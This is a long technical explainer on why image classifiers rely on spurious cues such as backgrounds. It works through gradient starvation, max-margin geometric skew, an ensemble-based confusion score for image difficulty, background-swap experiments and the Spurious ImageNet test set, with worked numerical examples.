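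Learning a simple cue first also slows the learning of other cues. Suppose the network has learned the ground colour but not yet the shape, and gives a probability of 0.95 to the animal that usually stands on that ground. Each image affects the weights in proportion to its error, $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. At the start, this error was 0.5 for each of the 1,000 images, or 500 in total. Now it is 0.05 for the 950 images with the usual ground and 0.95 for the other 50. Each group contributes 47.5, so the total error from which the network can learn shapes has fallen to 95, less than a fifth of its original value, and half of it comes from 50 images.

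If no image contradicted the ground colour, this force would fall towards zero. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" and demonstrated it with pictures of cats and dogs, modified so that light intensity indicated the class. The network classified the modified training and test pictures perfectly but failed on ordinary test pictures. It had not learned whiskers or body shapes, although the modified pictures still showed them.

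*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes an even simpler case, with two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap for a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Training for longer, or changing the optimiser, regularisation or architecture, did not restore the curved boundary.

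The paper's formal definition uses the strength $s_i$ of each feature in the training data and the network's response $z_j^*$ to each feature at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening the first feature weakens the final response to the second. The researchers prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when both occur to some degree in the same examples. The proof covers two classes and very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in the weights.

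This result concerns degrees of reliance. The definition does not distinguish core from spurious features, so a strong core feature can also starve a weak spurious one. *Gradient Starvation* notes that the effect can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is the same in the training and test images. The effect is harmful when the dominant feature is spurious and its correlation with the label changes. The cat and dog experiment is an extreme case because the cue predicted the label perfectly. In CIFAR-10, some planes appear over water, and training on those images still pushes the network somewhat toward learning the wings.

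### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues identified a second cause that would remain even after infinite training. If a linear classifier can separate the training images, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest images. Equivalently, this is the classifier with the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that gives every training image a score of at least 1 in the correct direction.

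In the two-input model, the max-margin classifier uses only the core input. Real images differ in how clearly they show the core feature, and the least clear image in a large group is likely to be less clear than the least clear one in a small group. As an invented and exaggerated example, suppose the lowest core value is 0.5 among the 950 images with the usual ground and 5 among the 50 others. The ground value is 1 when it agrees with the label and $-1$ when it does not.

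A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 2, and therefore a norm of 2, to give the least clear image a score of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. A classifier with a core weight of 0.4 and a ground weight of 0.8 gives that image $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.8 = 1$ and gives the least clear image among those with unusual ground $0.4 \times 5 - 0.8 = 1.2$. Its norm is only 0.89, so the max-margin classifier uses the ground. If the least clear image appears with the other ground colour, its score is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, and the classifier gets it wrong.

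The general theorem compares two norms. Let $r$ be the norm needed to classify just the images with unusual backgrounds from core features, divided by the norm needed to classify all the images that way. With a spurious input of $\pm 1$, and leaving out small correction terms, the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{spurious}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

In the example, $r = 0.2/2 = 0.1$, so the bounds are 0.37 and 9, and the actual weight of 0.8 lies between them. When images with unusual backgrounds are rare, $r$ is small and the lower bound approaches 1. When these images are as hard to classify as the full set, $r$ is 1 and the upper bound is 0.

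The argument depends on larger training sets requiring larger norms. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this for linear classifiers on handwritten digits and on two CIFAR-10 classes. They did not explain it, but suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult images. Margin is less clearly defined for neural networks, so they measured how far the weights moved from their starting values, and this distance also grew with the number of images. Extending the theorem to real networks is therefore an analogy with some experimental support.

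### Ten line patterns in CIFAR-10

To see the effect with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Nagarajan and colleagues replaced some pixels with a vertical line through the middle of each of the three colour channels and a horizontal line through the first. Each of the four lines had a brightness of 0.25 or 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows 16 combinations. They assigned a different combination to each class.

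Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a training image of class $i$ has the pattern of class $j$. The researchers set $p_{ii} = 0.5$ for every class. For the other nine patterns the paper prints $p_{ij} = (1-p_{ii})/10$, which would give 0.05 each and a total of only 0.95. The probabilities add up to 1 with

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1-p_{ii}}{9} \approx 0.056,$$

which also agrees with the paper's description that the remaining half of the images get one of the other nine patterns at random.

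The classes are equally large, so an image with a given pattern has a probability of 0.5 of belonging to the matching class and 0.056 of belonging to each other class. The pattern is a class-specific cue, because one class is nine times as likely as any other. Yet its entropy is $\ln 6 = 1.79$, higher than the 1.38 of the white background in the previous section. Classifying cues by entropy alone can therefore give the wrong result for a cue that is much more common in one class but also occurs in all the others.

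Nagarajan and colleagues report that a 20-layer ResNet classified 84.6 percent of images correctly when the mix of patterns was the same as in training, and 72.5 percent after the correlation changed. We can use these averages to estimate its accuracy on images whose pattern matched their class and on the rest. If no image in the changed test set had the pattern of its own class, the estimates are 96.7 percent for matching images and 72.5 percent for the others. If the patterns in that set were random, the estimates are 99.7 and 69.5 percent. On either assumption the gap is at least 24 points, although the pattern matched the class in only half of the training images and the objects remained visible.

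The experiment shows that a class-specific cue can cause many errors in CIFAR-10 networks, but it does not include a shared cue for comparison. The lines also have exact positions and brightness levels, unlike natural backgrounds, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the effect of sea or sky.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a property can cause errors without carrying any information about the class. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to the third colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its class, and made the line brighter in the test images. Accuracy fell by at least 27 points. The third channel also contains a faint copy of the object, and they argue that the weights that detect the object also respond to the line. When they removed the object from that channel and kept the line, the change in brightness had no effect.

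### Memorised exceptions and larger networks

A network can also fit a training image by memorising it, using details that help with no other image. The networks in the 2022 study fitted all their CIFAR-10 training images, but this does not show whether they recognised the wings of any planes over water or memorised the pictures of them.

A network can rely on a spurious cue and still reach low training error by memorising the pictures that the cue misclassifies. Suppose a network that relies on ground colour misclassifies 50 of the 1,000 cow and camel pictures and has to memorise them. Relying on ground colour would require less memorisation than relying on shape if poor picture quality made a shape-based network misclassify 100 pictures, but more if the shape-based network misclassified only 20.

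In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proposed that large networks tend to learn the solution that requires less memorisation. They grouped images by label and spurious attribute and recorded the error rate of the worst group. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, the label was blond or non-blond hair and the spurious attribute was gender. In Waterbirds, the label was waterbird or landbird and the spurious attribute was a water or land background. They gave rare groups more weight during training so that every group counted equally.

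On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6 percent of the worst group in the test set. Networks wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60 percent of the worst group, although their average error was lower. The Waterbirds models were simpler classifiers of different sizes that used the features of a pretrained network. The best small model misclassified 26.6 percent of the worst group, and the best model that fitted all the training images misclassified 42.4 percent. The smallest groups, blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, had the highest errors.

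Simulations with artificial data supported this explanation. With 90 percent of the examples in the majority groups and a spurious feature much less noisy than the core feature, worst-group error rose from 28.5 percent for the best small model to about 55 percent for large ones. When the groups were equal in size, or when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues also proved, for a linear model, that the squared norm of a solution based on the spurious feature needs to grow only with the number of minority examples, while the squared norm of a solution based on a noisy core feature grows with the total number of examples. The spurious cue therefore allows smaller weights, as with geometric skew. Giving rare groups more weight in the loss does not help a large linear model, because the max-margin classifier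 depends on the examples themselves and not on how they are weighted.

In the same study, with ordinary training, which weights every image equally, the worst-group error was high for small and large networks alike, while average error fell as size increased. The study's results therefore do not imply that larger networks make more errors on CIFAR-10.1 or CINIC-10. They are compatible with the close relation between ID and OOD accuracy that Miller and colleagues found, because average error over a whole test set can fall while error on a small group stays high.

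### The size of the training steps

Nagarajan and colleagues derived their formulas for infinitely small training steps. In practice, people choose the step size, or learning rate, and Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on spurious cues. They tested networks on artificial data, modified versions of CIFAR-10, and photograph datasets including CelebA and Waterbirds. In one modified version, Corrupted CIFAR-10, the spurious cue is the type of image corruption, which points to the wrong class in 10 percent of the training images.

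Barsbey and colleagues attribute part of the effect to training images that contradict the spurious cue and that the network misclassifies with high confidence. The network gives the correct label of such an image a probability near 0, so the error $1 - p_y$ is close to its maximum of 1 and the image strongly influences the weights. This fits the account of gradient starvation, in which a few contradictory images supply much of the gradient for learning the core feature. Two networks with the same architecture and training images can therefore rely on a spurious cue to different degrees.

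## Measuring how far trained networks disagree about an image

Chance also affects which cues a network relies on. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so two runs with the same settings produce different networks. If both networks make the same prediction for a test image, that prediction probably depends on a core feature or spurious cue that training picks up every time. If their predictions differ, no cue in the image was strong enough to produce the same prediction in both runs. Şimşek and colleagues used this idea to give each test image a confusion score.

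### The confusion score, step by step

The score requires an ensemble, which here means several networks trained on the same images from different random starts.

1. Train $M$ networks on the same labelled images.
2. After each epoch (one pass through the training images), run the test image $x$ through all $M$ networks and average the probabilities they give to each class.
3. Compute the entropy of the averaged probabilities.
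4. After the last epoch, average these entropies over all $T$ epochs.

If $f_t^{(i)}(x)$ is the list of ten probabilities from network $i$ after epoch $t$, the averaged prediction and its entropy are

$$p_t(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_t^{(i)}(x), \qquad s_t(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_t^j(x)\,\ln p_t^j(x)$$

and the confusion score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t(x)$$

As before, the entropy can range from 0 to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. An even split between two classes gives 0.69.

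The following table works through one epoch for two invented images and three networks. Classes that are not listed have a probability of 0.

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane in a blue sky | plane 0.98, bird 0.02 | plane 0.96, bird 0.04 | plane 0.97, bird 0.03 | plane 0.97, bird 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Grey deer on white | bird 0.8, deer 0.2 | deer 0.7, ship 0.3 | car 0.6, ship 0.4 | deer 0.30, bird 0.27, ship 0.23, car 0.20 | 1.38 |

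The plane's entropy is $0.97 \times 0.030 + 0.03 \times 3.51 = 0.13$. The deer's entropy is close to that of an even split among four classes.

Suppose training lasts 200 epochs. The plane has an entropy of 1.5 after the first epoch, 0.5 after the second and 0.13 after each later one, so its confusion score is 0.14. The deer stays at 2.2 for ten epochs and then alternates between 1.1 and 1.7, so its score is 1.44.

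### How much of the score is disagreement

Şimşek and colleagues describe the score as the amount of disagreement about an image, but it also includes the uncertainty of each single network. As *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) points out, the entropy of an averaged prediction combines the two. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, isolate the disagreement by subtracting the average entropy of the single networks:

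$$D(x) = H\big(\bar p(x)\big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H\big(f^{(i)}(x)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy and $\bar p$ is the averaged prediction. For the grey deer, the three networks have entropies of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.67, which average 0.59. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1.38, so $D = 0.78$, computed from unrounded values. A little more than half of the 1.38 therefore comes from disagreement. For the plane, $D$ is only 0.001.

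$D$ can't be negative or exceed the entropy of the average, so the networks must nearly agree when that entropy is low. They can also agree when it is high. In the earlier example of a faint dog on a white background, a single network gave 0.20 to each of four wrong classes. For ten identical copies of that network, the entropy of the average on this image would be 1.96, and $D$ would be 0.

The 2022 study does not report $D$, but it shows that averaging the predictions of the ten ResNet-18 networks improved accuracy mainly on images with high scores. Averaging identical predictions would not have changed the accuracy, so the networks disagreed about some of these images.

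### The networks and their results

To obtain the scores, Şimşek and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The copies differed in their initial weights and the order of the training images. They trained each copy for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images with a learning rate of 0.01, using Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They normalised the colour channels but used no data augmentation.

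| Images | Accuracy, epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 100 | Mean confusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 test | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.357 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.550 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.538 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.640 |

These networks were weak, so some images with high scores may be easy for a better network. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues had already trained a ResNet that misclassified only 3.99 percent of CIFAR-10 test images (*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, 2018).

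All three OOD sets have a higher mean score than the CIFAR-10 test set, but the mean alone does not determine accuracy. CIFAR-10.2 has a slightly lower mean score than CIFAR-10.1, yet the networks were slightly less accurate on it. Accuracy falls by 12 points both from the CIFAR-10 test set to CIFAR-10.1 and from CIFAR-10.2 to CINIC-10, but the mean score rises by 0.19 in the first case and only 0.10 in the second.

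The CINIC-10 mean may be too low if it includes the CIFAR-10 images in the full test split. In that case, assuming scores near 0 for the CIFAR-10 images the networks trained on, the mean for the ImageNet images alone would be about 0.77.

### Three phases of training

Şimşek and colleagues also plotted how the entropies of all test images change from epoch to epoch, and divide training into three phases.

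In the first phase, up to about epoch 5, the networks learn quickly, and the loss decreases on both training and test images. After one epoch, most test images still have an entropy close to 2.30, as if the networks were guessing. Within a few more epochs, the entropy of the easiest images falls sharply.

The second phase lasts until about epoch 10. Training accuracy rises from 91 to 98 percent, and many more test images reach the lowest range of entropy. The training loss continues to fall. The test loss begins to rise even though test accuracy still improves slightly, because the loss also depends on how confident the wrong answers are. If the probability of the correct class drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the image was probably misclassified before and still is, but its loss increases from 2.3 to 4.6.

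In the third phase, memorisation, the networks fit the last 2 percent of the training images, and growing weights make their predictions more confident everywhere. Şimşek and colleagues consider this phase benign because accuracy on the test sets still rises by up to two points.

The score is also less useful for training images, because the networks memorise them. By the end of training, the networks classify every training image correctly and with high confidence, so easy and hard training images have almost the same entropy. Entropy varies much more across test images.

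### Averaging over epochs and networks

The entropy of a single test image can change considerably between epochs. After epoch 10, its standard deviation across epochs averaged 0.112 for CIFAR-10 test images and between 0.145 and 0.152 for the three OOD sets. These values are roughly a quarter to a third of the mean scores. The entropy of the easiest images, however, falls early and stays low.

Şimşek and colleagues suggest two causes: the ten networks learn difficult images at different speeds, and a single network often changes a correct answer to a wrong one late in training. Scores from epochs 60 and 61 could therefore rank the same images differently, and averaging over epochs smooths out these differences.

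According to the paper, the average also reflects the order in which the networks learn the images. With 200 epochs, this effect is small for images learned early. The first ten epochs make up 5 percent of the average and can add at most $0.05 \times 2.30 = 0.115$ to a score. An image learned at epoch 2 and one learned at epoch 8 get nearly the same score if their later entropies are equal.

The number of networks matters too. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, use a standard formula for the reliability of a score, which is the share of the differences between images that would reappear with new random starts. If one network's score has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $K$ such scores has

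$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

If one network has a reliability of 0.5, ten networks together would have a reliability of 0.91. This is only a rough guide for the confusion score, because that score is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities.

Even a reliable score can rank individual images in the wrong order. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 forty times and computed several difficulty scores for the training images. From one set of five runs to a separate set of five, the median image moved by 3 to 10 percent of the ranking, depending on the score, and 5 to 20 percent of images moved from one half of the ranking to the other. Hard images usually varied more than easy ones. The researchers did not test the confusion score, which uses ten networks instead of five, but images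 near the border between two of its ranges could easily switch ranges in the same way.

### A score without labels

The formulas don't use the test image's label, so researchers can compute the score for any collection of unlabelled images. Labels still affect the score indirectly, because the networks learn from labelled training images and Şimşek and colleagues used the labelled CIFAR-10 test set to decide when to stop training.

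The score is computed without the label, so a low score does not mean the networks are right. If all three networks in the example gave 0.97 to "ship" and 0.03 to "plane" for a plane over the sea, the entropy would be 0.13, the same as for the plane in the blue sky. Researchers need the labels to tell which low-scoring images the networks got wrong.

A low score also does not mean that people find the picture clear. Singh and Pakrashi compared eight pretrained networks, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with human annotators, about 51 for each test image. All eight networks chose the same class for 83.5 percent of the images, while the annotators were unanimous for only 35.7 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since one careless answer out of 51 breaks unanimity. The rank correlation between a single network's uncertainty and human disagreement avoids this problem, and it was modest,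 ranging from 0.24 to 0.55 across CIFAR-10 and a facial expression dataset.

### Other measures of difficulty

Researchers had several ways to measure the difficulty of an image before the confusion score. The table includes them and two more recent measures.

| Measure | What it requires | Result for one image | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion score | An ensemble at every epoch | 0 to 2.30 for ten classes | Whether the answer is right |
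| Prediction depth | The layers of one trained network and the training set | A layer number | Whether the answer is right |
| Forgetting count | One network during training and the image's label | Number of changes from right to wrong | The wrong class and the size of the change |
| Two-run disagreement | Two trained networks | Same answer or different answers | Errors that both networks make |
| Cumulative sample loss | One network at every epoch and the label | Mean loss | How the wrong classes divide the remaining probability |
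| Signed entropy integral | One network at every epoch and the label | A positive or negative sum | Whether a small sum reflects confidence or cancellation |

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced prediction depth. At each layer, the method finds the 30 training images whose internal values are most similar to those of the new image and takes their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label matches the network's final answer onward through the remaining layers. On several datasets, an image's prediction depth in one network predicted how consistently 24 others classified it, so it can partly replace an ensemble. Most networks gave the same answer for images with a low depth, even when that answer was wrong. Şimşek and colleagues object that it is unclear how to compare depths between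 networks with very different numbers of layers.

Toneva and colleagues count how often a network misclassifies a training image after classifying it correctly the last time it appeared. They found 15,628 CIFAR-10 training images, 31 percent of the total, that the network learned and never forgot in any of five runs. One example is a plane in a clear sky. The counts had a correlation of 89 percent between runs, but they depend only on whether each answer is right, so a drop in the correct class's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can count as much as a drop from 0.99 to 0.01.

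Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks and measured the share of unlabelled test images on which their answers differed. For pairs trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times this disagreement rate. The match seems surprising, since two networks can make the same mistake. Let $a$ be the share of images for which both give the same wrong answer, $b$ the share for which exactly one is right, and $c$ the share for which they give different wrong answers. Then

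$$\text{mean error} = a + \tfrac{b}{2} + c, \qquad \text{disagreement} = b + c$$

The error and the disagreement are equal when $a = b/2$. For example, with $a = 6$, $b = 12$ and $c = 0$ percent, both are 12 percent. If both networks gave the same wrong label to another 10 percent of images in a new test set, instead of classifying them correctly, the error would rise to 22 percent and the disagreement would stay at 12 percent.

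Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often each class is correct. They found the rates approximately equal under many changes of image style, but not, for example, when networks trained on photographs classified sketches. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that calibration can worsen as disagreement rises, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels. Şimşek and colleagues criticise the method for missing errors that both networks share, such as those caused by a class-specific cue. The confusion score alone also misses these errors.

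A measure that uses the label can detect them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the cumulative sample loss, which is a training image's cross-entropy loss averaged over all epochs. The misclassified plane over the sea, with a probability of 0.03 for the correct class, has a loss of 3.5, compared with a loss of 0.03 for the plane in the sky.

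Many of these measures rank images similarly despite their different definitions. Kwok and colleagues found that one underlying dimension accounted for most of the variation among the scores they computed for CIFAR-10 training images. This supports using the measures to order images from easy to hard. However, measures that use labels should differ from those that don't when a network is confidently wrong, and such errors mostly disappear on training images as the network memorises the labels.

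The strongest recent measure of this family is the signed entropy integral, which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*. At each epoch, they take the entropy of the network's prediction, with a plus sign if the most probable class matches the recorded label and a minus sign if it does not. They then add up the values:

$$\text{SEI}(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sigma_t\,H\big(p_t(x)\big), \qquad \sigma_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the prediction is } y\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

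The method was designed to find wrong labels in training sets. On CIFAR-100N, a version of the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 with real annotation mistakes, it reached an F1 score of 81.4 percent, the best of eleven methods. The next best reached 79.2 percent. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled images that the method flags.

Further tests on medical images support both averaging over epochs and using labels. On skin lesion images with 20 percent wrong labels, concentrated in classes that networks often confuse, the full measure scored 59.4 percent, compared with 45.1 percent without the signs and 44.6 percent with only the last epoch. A mislabelled image and a hard but correctly labelled one can have nearly identical entropy curves, so a measure based on entropy alone, like the confusion score, cannot reliably distinguish them.

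The signed sum is less suited to finding confident errors on test images. Over 200 epochs with an entropy of 0.13, the clear plane would score +26 and the misclassified plane over the sea −26. An image with an entropy of 1.4 that the network misclassified throughout would score −280, so a threshold set to catch strongly negative sums would miss the plane over the sea. Mislabelled training images usually do have strongly negative sums, because training keeps pushing the network towards a label that doesn't match the picture, which keeps the entropy high. The network isn't trained on test images, so their entropy can be low from the first few epochs even when the answer is wrong.

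## Confident errors caused by another class's cue

Ten networks trained from different random initializations can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a test picture shows a plane with hidden wings over the sea. The picture contains little evidence for "plane", but it contains water, which was strong evidence for "ship" in the training images. Because water is a simple cue, all ten networks learn it within the first few epochs, and they all answer "ship".

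The invented logits from earlier show why different networks make the same prediction. The sea added 3 to the logit for "ship", and a faint plane added 1 to the logit for "plane". Across ten real networks, these values might range from 2.5 to 3.5 for the sea and from 0.5 to 1.5 for the faint plane, but "ship" would have the higher logit in every network. A clear plane adds about 5, so every network would predict "plane". The networks' predictions would differ only for planes whose core features add roughly 3.

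The confusion score can be high even when all the networks agree. With logits of 3 and 1, each network gives "ship" a probability of only 0.65, and the average of ten identical predictions has an entropy of 1.38. But the weights keep growing late in training, which makes the logits larger. If all the logits double, the probability of "ship" rises to 0.96 and the entropy falls to 0.22. An error therefore gets a low score only if a rival class's cue outweighs the core feature by a wide margin in nearly every network.

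### Low-score errors in CIFAR-10 and its successors

Şimşek and colleagues describe the following patterns in the misclassified images with the lowest confusion scores in each class, drawn from the CIFAR-10 test set and the three OOD sets.

| True class | What the picture shows | Networks' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | Sea background, no clear wings or tail | Ship |
| Dog | Pointed ears | Cat |
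| Bird | Spread, sharp wings against a blue sky | Plane |
| Bird | Earthy ground, green and brown colours, dotted texture | Frog |
| Bird or dog | Grass or other greenery, no clear features of the animal | Horse or deer |

Not all of these cues are spurious, because the ears and wings are core features of the rival classes. Birds have at least three rival classes here, so which mistake the network makes depends on where the bird is.

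In most of these pictures, the features of the true class are missing or hard to see. Şimşek and colleagues observe that when those features are clear, the networks can classify the picture correctly despite the other class's cue, as with the clear plane in the invented example.

Low-score errors are also usually present from the start of training and persist through it, as one would expect if a simple cue learned early causes them. Among the images with the lowest scores, the networks rarely forgot the easy ones and rarely classified the hard ones correctly at any stage. At higher scores, the networks kept learning and forgetting the same images, so the separation between easy and hard images disappeared.

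The evidence for these readings is weak, however. Şimşek and colleagues made them by eye and give no counts. They chose pictures that the networks had misclassified and could see the wrong answer while looking for a reason, and someone who knows that the network answered "ship" will notice water. To estimate the effect of the sea, one would also have to count the planes over water that the networks classified correctly. Some low-score errors come from wrong labels instead, since many of the "trucks" that the networks called cars really are cars.

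### Swapping the background

An experiment can separate the two cues by changing the background but not the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with nine broad classes built from ImageNet categories: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class had 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

The researchers used a program to trace the outline of each object, then pasted the object onto the background of another picture. That background came from the object's own class, a random class, or the next class in a fixed order. In the last version, all objects of one class had backgrounds from the same wrong class. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training images.

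| Test pictures | Trained on ordinary pictures | Trained on about four times as many | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86.0% | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| Pasted, own-class background | 73.8% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
| Pasted, random-class background | 53.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| Pasted, next-class background | 48.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Background only | 40.5% | 43.6% | 14.6% |

Cutting and pasting alone lowers the first network's accuracy by 12 points, so the useful comparison is between the pasted pictures. Accuracy is 20 points lower with a background from a random class than with one from the right class, and 25 points lower with one from the next class. With four times as many training images, these drops are still 14 and 19 points.

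The network trained on random backgrounds is a control, because the backgrounds in its training images carried no information about the label. Its accuracy is about 71 percent whatever the background, so the mismatched pictures are not inherently harder. The other two networks do worse on them because of what they learned about backgrounds.

Accuracy is lower with next-class backgrounds than with random ones partly because of how the sets were made. If the random draw includes the object's own class, about one picture in nine in the random set has a background that matches the object. Without those pictures, the first network's accuracy on random backgrounds would be about 51 percent, only 2 points above its result for next-class backgrounds. A small difference makes sense because each mismatched picture in either set has the background of only one wrong class.

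Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on the next-class pictures, where each object's background came from the following class, so a bird always had a background from the class after "bird". The network scored 78 percent on new pictures of this kind but only 48 percent when objects had backgrounds from their own class. Given backgrounds alone, it was right 8 percent of the time, less than the 11 percent expected from guessing. It had evidently learned to connect each background with the class before the one the background came from, so even an arbitrary pairing became a class-specific cue.

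Accuracy does not show which wrong class a network predicts, so Xiao and colleagues searched for backgrounds that would make a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. They found at least one such background for 87.5 percent of the objects. One background from an insect picture made the network classify about half of all non-insect objects as insects, although most insect backgrounds had much less effect.

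The 87.5 percent figure is the worst case for each object. On unmodified test pictures, backgrounds misled the network trained on ordinary pictures only about 3 percent of the time. In those cases, it recognised the object on a random background but gave the full picture the same wrong class as the background alone. Such cases make up roughly a fifth of its mistakes, since its error rate is 14 percent. The network depends heavily on backgrounds, but most backgrounds in an ordinary test set point to the right class.

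Training on all of ImageNet reduced this dependence. The gap between own-class and random-class backgrounds was 6 points for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 14 points for one trained on the larger nine-class set. Four other ImageNet models had gaps of 8 to 14 points. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the reduction. Dividing the nine classes into 144 finer ones narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding images of the same classes hardly changed it. They did not explain the rest of the difference.

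### A search through all ImageNet classes

Background swaps treat the whole background as one cue. To find individual cues, Neuhaus and colleagues examined the components that make up each class's logit in a trained network.

They keep the last layer's products of inputs and weights separate. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of inputs to the last layer for image $x$, and $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$, then

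$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x), \qquad f_k(x) = \sum_j \psi_k(x)_j + b_k$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, $f_k(x)$ is the logit, and $b_k$ is a constant. Their network, a ResNet-50, has 2,048 such products for each class.

They then take all training images of class $k$, compute the average list $\bar\psi_k$, and measure how the products vary around it:

$$C = \sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\psi_k(x_s) - \bar\psi_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x_s) - \bar\psi_k\big)^T$$

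Here $I_k$ is the set of training images of the class. The eigenvectors of this matrix, $v_1, v_2, \dots$, are the principal components. The first is the direction in which the products vary most from image to image, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. Component $l$ contributes

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = S_l \sum_j v_{lj}\,\big(\psi_k(x)_j - \bar\psi_{kj}\big), \qquad S_l = \sum_j v_{lj}$$

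to the logit, where $v_{lj}$ and $\bar\psi_{kj}$ are the $j$-th entries of $v_l$ and $\bar\psi_k$. These contributions add up exactly:

$$f_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j \bar\psi_{kj} + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

Suppose "hummingbird" had only two products, one for the bird and one for the feeder. The bird's product is 4 in every training image. The feeder's product is 3 in two images out of ten and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.6. Only the feeder's product varies, so the first component consists of the feeder alone. It adds 2.4 to the logit when a feeder is present and subtracts 0.6 when there is none.

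The example also suggests that the method is better suited to cues that occur in only some of a class's pictures, such as the feeder. The bird's product never varies, so it ends up in the constant term, and a background present in every picture of the class would too.

People could not inspect 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes, so Neuhaus and colleagues narrowed them to ten per class. They first took the 128 components with the most variation and generated a picture for each, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels, within a fixed limit, to maximize the component's contribution. They then kept the ten components whose pictures had the highest probability for the class. If such a picture shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to cause that prediction.

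This step required an adversarially robust network, one trained to withstand small pixel changes chosen to fool it. With an ordinary network, the same procedure produces meaningless noise.

A researcher then looked at the generated picture, the five training images with the largest contribution, and heat maps of the regions responsible. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated picture and the training images mainly showed something other than the object and the heat maps fell mostly outside it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 spurious components. After a second person checked them, 322 remained, across 233 classes.

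Singla and Feizi had reported more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes, but they did not require a feature to be able to trigger the class without the object. They also examined single units with the largest average contribution, and several units often responded to the same thing. Their search missed the hummingbird feeder and found no spurious feature in 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later used for testing.

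### Test pictures with the cue but no object

To check the cues on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked pictures from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million, by the contribution of each spurious component. They looked for pictures that four differently trained classifiers all assigned to a class even though the object was absent. They found 77 such pictures for "hummingbird", many showing red flowers, and 179 for "freight car", which the classifiers associated with graffiti. This agreement resembles the agreement behind low-score errors, except that these classifiers differed in design as well as in their random starts.

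The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 pictures for each of 100 cues from 100 classes. The cues include eucalyptus leaves for "koala", shop fronts for "bookshop", and houses along a river for "gondola". A picture qualified only if two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers predicted the cue's class.

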